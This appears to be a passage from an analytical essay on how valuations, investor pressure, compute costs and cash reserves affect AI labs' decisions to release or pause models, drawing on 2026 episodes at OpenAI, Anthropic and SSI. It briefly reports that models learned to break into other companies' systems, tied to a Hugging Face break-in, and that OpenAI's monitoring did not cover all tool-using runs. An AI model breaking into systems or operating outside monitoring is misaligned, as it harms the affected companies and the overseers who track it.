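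Financial pressure doesn't always favor release. A lab that keeps its best model private gives up sales, but can still use the model to write code and do research. In August, Anthropic described an internal "Model 2" that it used heavily and had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions, so the company may not have been giving up sales for the sake of safety. Investors might even prefer that a lab keep a model private if the model helps it build a better product sooner. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A lab could satisfy critics of its releases and still take most of the risk where the public can't see it.

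### How a valuation could make a lab hurry

Investors who value a lab at $1 trillion are mostly paying for profits it hasn't made yet. If they require a 20% annual return, a safety pause that delays all those profits by six weeks makes the lab worth about 2% less, a loss of $20 billion. If rivals keep working during the pause and permanently take a tenth of the lab's future profits, the loss rises to about 12%, or $120 billion. Most of the loss therefore comes from rivals that don't pause, which is why labs find it much easier to support a slowdown that applies to everyone.

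At SSI's old valuation of $32 billion, the same 12% would be a loss of less than $4 billion, but it would still be the same share of the owners' wealth. A high valuation by itself may therefore affect a lab's choices less than the growth investors expect. Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a lab running six weeks behind schedule would have about 16% less revenue than planned at any given date, and a listed company would have to explain the shortfall to shareholders within months.

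Staff who own shares lose money along with investors when growth disappoints. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff were on the same side as its investors. By 2026 the company was worth about ten times as much, yet it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns. Owning shares can make employees reluctant to slow down, but those who have sold some can afford to object or resign. A lab's rules on when staff can sell may therefore influence how freely they speak.

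Fixed compute bills add to the pressure, though a lab can use idle chips to serve customers or run safety experiments if its contracts and the chips allow it. The larger danger is that a lab commits to so much compute that it can pay the bill only by steadily releasing better models. By then, it will have decided several years earlier to move quickly, and a cautious executive can't easily reverse that decision.

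Labs that need to raise money again have to keep future investors interested. SoftBank's deadline shows how an investor can influence a lab with money it hasn't paid yet, and Amodei's message to staff acknowledged a softer form of that influence. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the cost of training pushes labs to release slightly better models often and to announce how dangerous their models are. They support this with the industry's finances rather than with examples of investors changing a particular release, so it remains a plausible theory. The timing of releases and warnings sometimes fits it. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that in two weeks around June 2026, both companies warned that AI was advancing too fast for regulators, released their most powerful models so far and filed confidential papers to go public.

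### Patience and safety work cost money too

The opposite argument is that a lab with large reserves can delay a release. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand shortly before its listing, by Mowshowitz's count from the prospectus, so it could delay its next model without risking running out of cash. A lab with two months of money left might have had to release its model or close. SSI makes a stronger version of this argument, since it has no product to delay, but even a lab with customers can use its savings to get through a bad quarter. How long the money lets a lab wait depends on what the lab has promised in return. A reserve helps less if suppliers expect to receive it as rent.

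Safety work has also become expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, so a lab that spends $1 billion running such models would need about $200 million more for monitoring. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources toward safety during the August pause. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Smaller labs would find it harder to move resources or staff in this way.

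OpenAI's experience suggests that money alone doesn't ensure adequate safety. It had raised $122 billion by the end of March 2026, but before the Hugging Face break-in its monitoring didn't cover every training run and test in which models used tools. It expanded the coverage only afterward. The funding had also paid for models that were better at breaking into systems. If a lab doubles its research budget and still gives a tenth of it to safety, its safety spending doubles, but so does the amount of capability research it has to keep under control.

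### What hindsight leaves out

All five episodes became news, which makes them a poor sample of how labs usually behave. OpenAI announces its pauses, and journalists look for disputes between staff and executives. But outsiders are unlikely to hear about a manager who cancels a week of tests because a funding round is about to close, or an investor who privately advises a lab to wait. Labs could have made hundreds of such decisions since 2023, and the public record doesn't show whether money usually made them more or less cautious.

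Valuations also rose as the models became more dangerous. OpenAI was worth about $86 billion when its board removed Altman and $1.25 trillion three years later. In that time, its models had learned to break into other companies' systems. OpenAI stopped work more often when it was richer, but it also had much more reason to stop. A poorer lab with the same models might have paused for longer or not at all, but none of these episodes includes such a lab for comparison.

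Almost any decision a lab makes can also be easily explained by pointing to money. If Anthropic releases a model quickly, critics can say that it wants revenue, and if it delays one, they can say that it wants to look responsible to customers and regulators or to slow down its rivals. Either explanation might be correct in a particular case, but a theory of investor pressure that fits both decisions equally well can't be used to predict whether a lab will delay a release when its researchers ask for more time.
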